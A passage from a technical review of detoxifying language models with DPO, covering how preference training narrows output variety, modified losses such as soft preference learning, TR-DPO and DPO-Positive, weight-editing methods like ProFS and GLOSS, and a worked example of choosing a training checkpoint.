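| Maths | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The shares are approximate because only prompts with at least two correct replies count. The base model gives fewer correct replies, so its score may be based on a different and easier set of prompts.

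The narrowing makes majority voting, in which a developer samples many answers and takes the most common one, less useful. On GSM8K, majority voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already much more accurate, and its 16 answers were nearly identical, so the extra answers added little information. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, majority voting reduced every model's accuracy.

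The same calculation would work for toxicity experiments, with "harmless" in place of "correct". Researchers would also need to exclude irrelevant replies, because some of a base model's variety comes from text unrelated to the prompt.

### How a 60:40 preference becomes 58:1

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce variety too. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that it made summaries less varied both within and across prompts, by lexical and semantic measures. They found no meaningful difference for instruction following. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where DPO reduced variety far more in summaries than in replies to general instructions.

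Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the loss to the objective that both methods share. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer response A to response B, so that the difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model is log [p / (1 − p)]. The ideal model multiplies the reference odds of A against B by the exponential of this difference divided by β, which gives

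π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

So the objective raises the odds of the human preference to the power 1/β. If the reference model considers A and B equally likely, a 60:40 preference for A at β = 0.1 becomes odds of 1.5^10, or about 58:1. The table shows how often the ideal model would choose A over B.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
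| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

This is useful when A is harmless and B is abusive, but harmful when both are acceptable and annotators slightly favour one. If 55% of annotators prefer replies that open with an apology, the ideal model at β = 0.1 will apologise about 88% of the time. That would make the model's polite replies much more alike without reducing their toxicity.

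Slocum and colleagues report that annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, and much of this disagreement may be random error. Where it is, amplifying the majority preference can correct noisy labels. But the formula treats such errors and real differences in taste the same way.

The result describes the ideal model for a known split in preferences, and an actual run may stop long before reaching it.

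### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, starts from the fact that KL divergence has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = cross-entropy(π, π_ref) − entropy(π)

The entropy here is over whole responses rather than next tokens. Cross-entropy is high when the model writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. In ordinary DPO, β controls both. The new objective has a separate weight, α, for entropy:

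average r(x, y) + α × entropy(π) − β × cross-entropy(π, π_ref)

The ideal odds become

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

Setting α = β gives ordinary DPO, and a larger α makes the output more varied. With β = 0.1, α = 0.2 and equal reference probabilities, the 60:40 preference becomes odds of 1.5^5, or about 7.6:1. At α = 1, it stays at 60:40.

Reducing toxicity requires a moderate value of α. If 99% of people prefer the harmless reply, α = 1 would make the model choose the toxic one 1% of the time, which is far too often. At α = 0.2, the odds against the toxic reply are 99^5 to 1, or about 9.5 billion to 1. In theory, a developer could recover some variety among harmless replies while keeping toxic ones extremely rare. Slocum and colleagues don't test this in their main experiments, which measure quality and diversity but not toxicity.

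A larger α also weakens the reference model's influence. If the reference model gives a sensible reply 100 times the probability of a garbled one, and the two replies have equal rewards, the ratio falls to 10 when α is twice β. This may be one reason quality eventually drops when α is high.

The usual way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, but this flattens the probabilities of each token separately, so small errors accumulate. If the chance of a nonsense token rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one in a 200-token response rises from 18% to 87%. Soft Preference Learning instead aims to flatten the probabilities of whole responses while keeping their ranking, so the best response remains the most likely.

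In one demonstration, an ordinary DPO model was asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and kept reusing the same name and relationship to the patient. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more, but some contained non-words. Setting α to twice β gave similar variety with far fewer errors.

In a broader test, the researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct on the Helpful and Harmless data for 5,000 steps and sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine pairings. In six of them, it also beat three other sampling methods designed to preserve quality at high temperatures.

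The extra variety helped most with hard maths problems. On the hardest GSM8K questions, with 128 attempts at each, the method solved 10% more than ordinary DPO. On easy and medium questions, ordinary DPO did best.

DPO has no explicit target for dividing probability among several successful actions. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models that act in games and simulated web shops with a method that sets target odds for the successful actions and ranks them all above failures. These models succeeded more often than models trained with DPO and used a wider range of successful strategies. A similar loss could treat several harmless replies as acceptable alternatives, but nobody seems to have tried this for toxicity.

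### Fine-tuning can also increase variety

Skobelev and colleagues (September 2026) show that supervised fine-tuning can increase or decrease diversity. They measure the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divide it by the same probability for people. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied.

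In one study, researchers fine-tuned four instruction-following models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured variety with a ratio that is 1 at the human level and higher when answers are too uniform. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth started close to 1, but a small amount of training made it worse, raising its ratio on one survey to 2.22. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on every survey.

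The researchers repeated the experiment with programming problems, comparing programs by structural similarity because two programs rarely match exactly. Before fine-tuning, two models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level of variety.

They also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If supervised fine-tuning brings the model close enough to the human distribution, its diversity has to match too. This agrees with the Olmo 3 results, where diversity collapsed after training to imitate two models and partly recovered after training to imitate a broader set.

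More data won't have the same effect on DPO if people's preferences are divided. With a 60:40 split, two people's choices, picked at random, match 52% of the time. Two choices sampled from the ideal DPO model at β = 0.1 match about 97% of the time. Additional pairs bring the trained model closer to these amplified odds because they are the optimum of the DPO objective.

### Variety during longer runs

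None of these experiments tracked diversity throughout a long DPO run. Li, Yong and Bach compared models before and after training, and Karouzos and colleagues compared models at the ends of training stages. The amplification result suggests that variety should shrink as training approaches the ideal model. It may not shrink steadily, because next-token entropy rose before it fell in the runs by Shi and colleagues. Entropy also depends on wording, so it could stay high in a model that phrases one idea in many ways.

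Of these experiments, only the one by Li, Yong and Bach trained on toxicity pairs alone and measured diversity, and it measured only variety in wording. Its 25 continuations per prompt would be enough to calculate embedding distances too, both among all the continuations and among just the harmless ones.

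## What keeps toxicity low without damaging the text?

Building better preference pairs and choosing carefully which checkpoint to keep can prevent some of the damage without changing DPO. Modified losses can also limit drift, but researchers have tested most of them on summaries and chat quality, so their effect on toxicity is uncertain. In most published comparisons, editing a model's weights directly reduced toxicity more than DPO did, but it usually also raised perplexity more.

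### A larger β or a lower learning rate

With a larger β, pairs lose their influence at a smaller margin. The weight on a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when its margin reaches 22 nats at β = 0.1, or about 7 nats at β = 0.3.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1 and β = 0.3, and tested them on three chat benchmarks. The higher β shortened replies by 8% to 13% but lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 1 to 4 percentage points in all six comparisons. This is a substantial drop, since the win rates were only 10% to 21% at β = 0.1.

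The same researchers propose restricting how the weights can change. Their method, RoPO, multiplies each frozen weight matrix by a trainable rotation, which keeps the angles between its vectors fixed, and lets the vectors' lengths change. They had found that DPO disturbed these angles, and more so at lower β. RoPO had higher win rates and shorter replies than DPO at β = 0.1 on every benchmark with both models. Some of the benefit may come from training so few parameters, since RoPO adjusts only 0.0086% as many as DPO.

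In a short run, β probably matters less than the learning rate. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 whatever β is. β also multiplies the whole gradient, but optimisers such as RMSprop divide most of that factor out. The learning rate and the number of steps then largely determine how far the model drifts.

The best evidence on how the learning rate affects toxicity is still Li, Yong and Bach's test on mGPT, where higher rates gave lower toxicity but higher perplexity. This trade-off doesn't show that a lower rate is better. A fairer test would train models at several rates until each reached the same toxicity, then compare the text they generate.

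### A steeper penalty for moving away

DPO's derivation uses a KL penalty, which lets the ideal model raise a response's probability enormously for a modest reward. Huang and colleagues proposed a steeper penalty in 2024, called χ²-regularised preference optimization. It adds the χ² divergence, which depends on the square of the change in relative probability. Let z = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The same derivation then gives z + log z wherever DPO has log z, so the loss (apart from a cap used in the theory) is

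loss = −log σ(β × [(z_w + log z_w) − (z_l + log z_l)])

Suppose β = 0.1 and one response has a reward one unit higher than another, whose probability is the same as under the reference model. With the KL penalty alone, the ideal model makes the better response about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. With the χ² term added, the response becomes only 8.8 times as likely, because this ratio, z, must satisfy z + log z = 11.

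However, the new term does little when probabilities fall, because z is then close to zero. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 50, the bracket is still almost exactly 40 and the loss is 0.018, as in ordinary DPO. The method therefore limits extreme concentration of probability on a few responses much more directly than it prevents likelihood displacement.

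The χ² method's main attraction is a theoretical guarantee. Barla and colleagues explain that the trained model should perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's corresponding guarantee requires the data to cover every possible policy. But the χ² guarantee assumes that the responses came from the reference model's distribution. That assumption often fails, as in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 wrote some of the responses. It also fails for the steered toxicity pairs, because GPT-2 wrote the rejected responses under an intervention.

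### Agreement among several models

Barla and colleagues designed their own method, PEPO, to work without that assumption. It splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small set of added matrices on each. The loss for each part is

loss = −log σ(β × margin + λ)

where a positive λ slightly reduces the margin that a pair needs. In their experiments, λ made little difference, while the number of models mattered more.

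When generating text, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities so they add up to 1. The full formula also includes a correction for each model, which the invented example below leaves out.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite answer | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
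| Rambling answer | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Garbled text | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Averaging the models would give the garbled text a probability of 23%. Taking the lowest value reduces it to 8%, because model 1 hardly ever writes it.

Rescaling the probabilities directly would require listing every possible response, which is impossible. Instead, PEPO can draw a response from one model and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the models gives it, divided by the probability from the model that produced it. In the example, it would accept 60% of draws. The number of draws needed is inversely proportional to how much the models agree, so long replies could take a great deal of computation. The researchers therefore also use an approximation that combines the models one token at a time.

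PEPO's win rate held up better than DPO's over several epochs, but its guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a finite table of prompts and responses. For toxicity, a more practical concern is that PEPO's models can share a mistake. If a biased classifier ranked all the pairs, every part of the data would contain the same bias against dialect or identity words, and the models would agree on it. They might also agree on vague replies.

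### Moving the reference model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, take the opposite approach and let the reference model follow the trained one. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. A soft update blends the weights after every step:

new reference weights = α × current model weights + (1 − α) × old reference weights

A hard update instead copies the current model into the reference every τ steps.

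The researchers argue that resetting the reference can reduce drift, even though it allows the model to move further. The DPO loss becomes very flat once margins are large, which makes it hard for a model to recover after it has started to lower the probability of good text. A hard update resets the reference and returns every margin to zero. At β = 0.1, this raises the weight of a pair with a margin of 40 from 0.018 to 0.5. In a toy task, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences and raised that of the chosen ones.

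They also compared TR-DPO with DPO on Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge 500 test cases. The table gives the share of cases each method won, with TR-DPO first. The rest were ties.

| Reference update | Helpful and Harmless dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, α = 0.1 | 40.0%, 37.8% | 41.2%, 48.6% |
| Soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4%, 32.4% | 46.6%, 41.2% |
| Soft, α = 0.8 | 39.2%, 41.6% | 19.0%, 75.4% |
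| Hard, every 64 steps | 29.6%, 51.0% | 30.4%, 59.6% |
| Hard, every 512 steps | 41.8%, 34.2% | 47.4%, 42.0% |

TR-DPO's best settings gave a modest improvement, but updating the reference model too often did serious damage. One likely reason is that frequent updates keep the reference close to the model being trained, so every margin stays near zero. Pairs the model has already learned then keep almost their full weight, and TR-DPO loses the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found necessary to avoid degenerate text.

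The gain was larger on Llama 3 8B, where TR-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to between 27.3% and 27.7%. The most relevant test for toxicity used 150 provocative prompts and scored Pythia 2.8B's replies for coherence, helpfulness, harmlessness and two other qualities. At the same KL divergence from the original model, TR-DPO scored higher than DPO. That is encouraging, but a developer who uses TR-DPO has to measure divergence from the original model separately, because the loss compares the model with a reference model that changes during training.

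### Keeping good text likely

Another way to counter displacement is to add a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − η × log π_θ(y_w | x)

Here η sets the strength of the extra term, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss. Barla and colleagues note that this combination has a guarantee similar to the χ² method's if developers have a reference policy that the data cover well.

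The extra term matters most late in training. At β = 0.1, the strength with which the DPO term pushes up the chosen response falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.0018 at a margin of 40. With η = 0.01, the extra term is a fifth as strong as the DPO term at first and more than five times as strong at that margin. This should help when squeezing moves probability away from the chosen text, but it also means that a long run gradually turns into ordinary imitation of that text.

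Imitating the chosen text can harm a model when that text is worse than what the model would normally write. For example, further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse. Adding a likelihood term when training on the toxicity pairs could likewise make Llama worse, because it would pull the model harder towards GPT-2's writing.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

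loss = −log σ(β × [margin − λ × drop])

drop = max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_w | x))

The table compares it with DPO for β = 0.1 and an illustrative λ of 5. The margin is 40 in every row.

| Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | DPO loss | DPO-Positive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −2 | −42 | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| −10 | −50 | 0.018 | 1.313 |

In the last row, the DPO loss on the pair can barely fall further, while the DPO-Positive loss is higher than at the start of training. The model can reduce the DPO-Positive loss quickly by making the chosen response more likely again. The penalty disappears once the response returns to its original probability, so DPO-Positive puts less continuing pressure on the model to imitate the response than a constant likelihood term does.

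Neither method protects good text that isn't in the dataset. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, paraphrases of the chosen responses also lost probability, and a penalty on one exact wording may not prevent that.

The best chat models in the experiments by Shi and colleagues gave the chosen text moderate likelihoods, which is also evidence against keeping that text as likely as possible. A strong penalty could prevent a useful fall in likelihood. Starting with a small η or λ and checking whether the generated text improves makes more sense than aiming for the highest likelihood.

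### Building better pairs

Changing the loss can't fix training pairs whose texts differ in topic as much as in toxicity. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) prints four of the steered toxicity pairs that Lee and colleagues built. In one, the rejected text is about netball associations cancelling a competition and contains no abuse. In another, the preferred text is a plot summary and the rejected text is a favourable review.

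Uppaal and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong labels by training GPT-2 medium on 500 of these pairs, some with the preferred and rejected sides swapped.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity after DPO | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 29.78 |
| 10% | 42.1% | 29.58 |
| 20% | 44.6% | 29.70 |
| 30% | 45.8% | 29.73 |
| 40% | 48.0% | 29.84 |
| 50% | 51.4% | 29.95 |

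The original model's toxicity was 48%, so swapping 10% of the labels eliminated about 43% of the benefit. If the mislabeled pairs had only cancelled the effect of an equal number of correct pairs, the loss would have been closer to 20%. Early stopping may have increased the loss by ending the noisy runs sooner. Perplexity barely changed, so a developer who checked only fluency wouldn't have noticed the problem.

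In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu and Xie (2025) adapt DPO to noisy data by adding a setting, β′, that controls how much training relies on doubtful pairs. They report better text with both noisy and clean preferences. Checking the labels is still better where possible, because a loss can't easily distinguish a wrong label from a difficult but correct one.

The preferred reply should also answer the request. Suppose a user asks for a note to a neighbour who keeps parking in the wrong space, and the rejected reply is an abusive note. If the preferred reply is "I'm not sure what to say", the model learns to be evasive as well as polite. A polite note asking the neighbour to move the car is much better, because both replies then do the task and differ mainly in the abuse. The developer can add a second pair in which the polite note is preferred to the evasive reply.

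This advice has a limit, because very similar replies can cause likelihood displacement. If the polite and abusive notes share their first two sentences, the model gives those sentences the same probability in both notes, so they cancel exactly in the loss. The model learns only from what follows, and if that is similar too, both notes may become less likely. Two independently written notes on the same subject are therefore safer than a note and a copy with a single insult removed. Razin and colleagues' CHES score can identify pairs that are too similar.

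Most methods for building toxicity pairs also leave out degenerate text. A developer could sample replies from a late checkpoint, collect those with loops or broken sentences, and pair each one, as the rejected reply, with a clean reply to the same prompt. DPO would then directly lower the probability of some of the text that had become more likely. Sampling from the model itself should also reduce squeezing.

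The remedy probably works only for the kinds of failure in the sample. A model could learn to avoid exact loops but start repeating itself in slightly different words, so new checkpoints would need new samples. The success of adversarial DPO suggests that adding deliberately bad text to the comparison can preserve coherence, but that method used toxic text rather than degenerate text.

### Editing the weights instead

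Uppaal and colleagues avoid preference training altogether with a method called ProFS. It uses the same kind of pairs to find directions in the model's internal states that represent toxicity, then removes them from the weights:

1. Run the toxic and harmless texts through the model and record the internal state for each text at each chosen layer.
2. Subtract the harmless state from the toxic state for each pair.
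3. Remove the direction of the average harmless state, which mostly represents common words and punctuation.
4. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of vectors, to extract the top k directions, v_1 to v_k.
5. Replace each feed-forward output matrix W in those layers with (I − P)W, where P is the sum of v_i v_iᵀ and I leaves a vector unchanged.

After the last step, the layer can no longer add anything along the toxic directions. For example, if the toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer would have added (3, 1) to the internal state, the part along the toxic direction has length 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no toxic component.

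The third step is essential to keeping the text coherent. When the researchers skipped it on GPT-2, toxicity fell to 9.9%, far lower than with any of their other edits, but perplexity tripled to 94.9 and the model produced strings such as "c0","c0","c0".

They describe ProFS as a "denoised" version of one DPO step. In a simplified model with one trainable matrix W, the first DPO update is proportional to the average of

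w_chosen × h_chosenᵀ − w_rejected × h_rejectedᵀ

where each h is an internal state and each w is the output vector of the next token. Toxic directions appear in this average, along with common-word directions and random differences between the texts. DPO needs many pairs to average out the noise, while singular value decomposition extracts the strongest shared directions at once. Swapping a label only reverses the sign of a difference, which doesn't change the directions that the decomposition finds. That explains why ProFS reduced toxicity to 28.2% even with half the labels swapped.

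In GPT-2, the first DPO gradient overlapped with the toxic directions much more than a random matrix did, but the overlap was far from complete. This supports describing one step of DPO as the removal of a few directions, but not a full run. Yang and colleagues found that DPO's effect comes from shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, which are harder to describe that way.

Uppaal and colleagues compared DPO, using 2,000 pairs, with ProFS, using 500, on five models. Each cell gives the Detoxify score on the challenge prompts as a percentage, then the perplexity on WikiText-2.

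| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0, 29.7 | 36.4, 29.9 | 26.8, 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5, 7.5 | 36.4, 7.5 | 30.4, 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on instructions | 33.5, 8.2 | 24.0, 8.4 | 26.0, 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5, 14.7 | 45.3, 14.4 | 43.5, 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3, 13.2 | 43.7, 14.0 | 37.4, 14.5 |

ProFS gave lower toxicity than DPO in four models and higher perplexity in four. But DPO did unusually badly here, reducing GPT-2's toxicity by only 24%, compared with 54% in the original experiment by Lee and colleagues, who used about three times as many pairs. The table shows that editing with ProFS works better when there is little data, but not that it beats a well-trained DPO model. DPO also did better on the instruction-tuned Mistral, the model most like a chat model.

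ProFS looks better when judged on the text GPT-2 generates. The perplexity of that text, measured with GPT2-XL, was 18.5 for the original model and 19.0 after either DPO or ProFS. ProFS was also faster, taking 16 seconds with 500 pairs on one GPU, while DPO took 187.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee sensible replies, though. Uppaal and colleagues present an edited Mistral model's answer to a phishing request as a refusal. The answer starts with "You can't", but repeats itself in longer and longer versions and eventually predicts that the user will "probably succeed". It is free of abuse, but it contradicts itself and is a weak refusal.

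### A toxic subspace shared across layers

Duan, Yin and colleagues argue in *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) that ProFS picks up too much noise because it treats each layer separately. In Qwen3 0.6B, the top direction corresponded to swearwords in the middle layers but to unrelated words such as "Conference" in the first and last layers. When they added a toxic direction from a middle layer to the internal state at those outer layers, swearwords became the top candidates there too, which suggests that the layers share toxic directions.

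The GLOSS method collects candidate directions from every layer and scores each by how many of its top words are on a list of bad words. It keeps directions whose score exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, combines them into one shared set, and removes that set from the feed-forward weights. Removing random directions instead hardly changed toxicity and still raised perplexity, so the reduction depends on finding the right directions.

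The table compares GLOSS, which used 500 pairs, with DPO, which used 2,000. The two toxicity scores come from RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts, a newer set with longer prompts. Variety is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, and it falls when the text is repetitive. Consistency is the word-based similarity between the model's text and a Wikipedia article on the prompt's subject.

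| Model and method | Toxicity scores | Corpus perplexity | Variety | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B: original | 0.452, 0.614 | 10.60 | 5.414 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3 8B: DPO | 0.392, 0.376 | 11.28 | 5.406 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3 8B: GLOSS | 0.253, 0.134 | 11.38 | 5.351 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: original | 0.427, 0.643 | 9.71 | 5.442 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: DPO | 0.275, 0.293 | 10.71 | 5.284 | 0.362 |
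| Llama 3.1 8B: GLOSS | 0.245, 0.161 | 11.16 | 5.165 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3 14B: original | 0.469, 0.552 | 9.67 | 5.586 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 14B: DPO | 0.292, 0.372 | 9.92 | 5.348 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 14B: GLOSS | 0.214, 0.242 | 10.14 | 5.423 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 2 9B: original | 0.424, 0.459 | 15.76 | 5.401 | 0.364 |
| Gemma 2 9B: DPO | 0.291, 0.256 | 15.16 | 5.209 | 0.341 |
| Gemma 2 9B: GLOSS | 0.228, 0.215 | 17.37 | 4.938 | 0.358 |

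GLOSS gave lower toxicity than DPO on both sets of prompts in all four models. DPO had lower perplexity in all four, and better variety and consistency in three. Duan and colleagues claim that GLOSS preserves a model's abilities better, which is true compared with ProFS but mostly not compared with DPO.

GLOSS looks like a good trade for Qwen3 8B because it reduced toxicity far more than DPO with almost the same perplexity. For Gemma, the extra reduction was smaller and perplexity was 15% higher. The toxicity scores cover only 10 generated tokens, so they can't show whether longer replies stay coherent. Using a list of bad words may also make the method target profanity more than politely worded abuse, although the researchers point out that a classifier could replace the list.

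Their results for ProFS were less favourable than those of Uppaal and colleagues. On Llama 3.1 8B, ProFS had a toxicity score of 0.296 on RealToxicityPrompts, higher than DPO's, and variety fell to 4.243. Editing is quick and needs little data, but the choice of layers and directions matters.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, remove toxic directions from the model's final internal state during generation, without changing its weights. They find those directions from the gradients of words that made complete continuations toxic. This reduced toxicity by 38% in Mistral 7B and 34% in its instruction-tuned version. Developers can adjust the intervention's strength without retraining, which is useful if different products need different limits. The paper compares the method with other editing methods but not with DPO, so it isn't clear whether it or DPO would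 give better text at the same toxicity.

### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

Developers have to decide when to stop training, whatever loss and preference pairs they use. The example below shows one way to do this, using invented numbers. A developer saves seven checkpoints and tests each on 2,000 provocative prompts and 2,000 harmless requests. Toxicity is the share of replies to the provocative prompts that are toxic. Coherence, evasiveness and repetition are the shares of replies to the harmless requests that are coherent, evasive and repetitive, respectively. Semantic diversity is the average embedding distance between replies to the same harmless request.

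| Pairs seen | Training loss | Toxic | Coherent | Evasive | Repetitive | Semantic diversity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 20.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.45 | 11.0% | 90.5% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.39 | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.28 | 6.5% | 90.0% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 0.38 | 5 |
| 9,000 | 0.17 | 4.6% | 89.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% | 0.37 | 9 |
| 12,000 | 0.10 | 4.2% | 88.4% | 6.9% | 1.6% | 0.36 | 15 |
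| 18,000 | 0.05 | 3.0% | 85.1% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 0.31 | 28 |
| 24,000 | 0.02 | 1.8% | 79.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% | 0.24 | 47 |

The developer sets the limits before training, so that a very low toxicity score can't tempt anyone to relax them later. In this example, coherence may fall by at most 3 points, evasiveness may rise by at most 2 points and repetition by at most 1 point, and the model must keep at least 90% of its original semantic diversity. The rule is then:

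1. Discard every checkpoint that breaks a limit.
2. Find the lowest toxicity among the rest.
3. Treat any checkpoint whose toxicity is within two standard errors of that value as a tie.
4. Among the tied checkpoints, keep the one with the lowest KL divergence.

The checkpoints at 18,000 and 24,000 pairs break all four limits. Of the others, the one at 12,000 pairs has the lowest toxicity, at 4.2%. The checkpoint at 9,000 pairs is only 0.4 points worse, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.65 points if the samples are independent), so the two are tied. The checkpoint at 6,000 pairs is 2.3 points worse, more than three standard errors, so it isn't tied with them. The developer keeps the checkpoint at 9,000 pairs because it has the lower KL divergence of the tied pair, 9 instead of 15.

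Anyone choosing a checkpoint by toxicity or training loss alone would have picked the last one. If 50 of every 1,000 real requests were provocative and the rest harmless, the last checkpoint would give about 1.4 fewer toxic replies per 1,000 requests than the checkpoint at 9,000 pairs. It would also give about 138 more evasive replies and 97 more incoherent ones, and some replies would be both.

The training loss and toxicity score don't reflect this because neither measures whether the replies are useful. KL divergence rises throughout, but it doesn't identify which kind of damage has occurred, so the rule uses it only to break ties.

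The limits should depend on the product. The developer of a children's tutor might accept more evasiveness for fewer toxic replies, while the developer of a writing assistant might insist on more variety. The entropy signs that Shi and colleagues describe take little compute to track between checkpoints and could prompt an earlier full test.

The developer should then repeat the test on new prompts, because the selected checkpoint may have passed by luck, and train with at least two more random seeds to see whether checkpoints from the same part of the run pass. If no checkpoint reaches an acceptable toxicity within the limits, longer training is unlikely to help. It would make more sense to try better preference pairs, a different learning rate or an edit to the weights.
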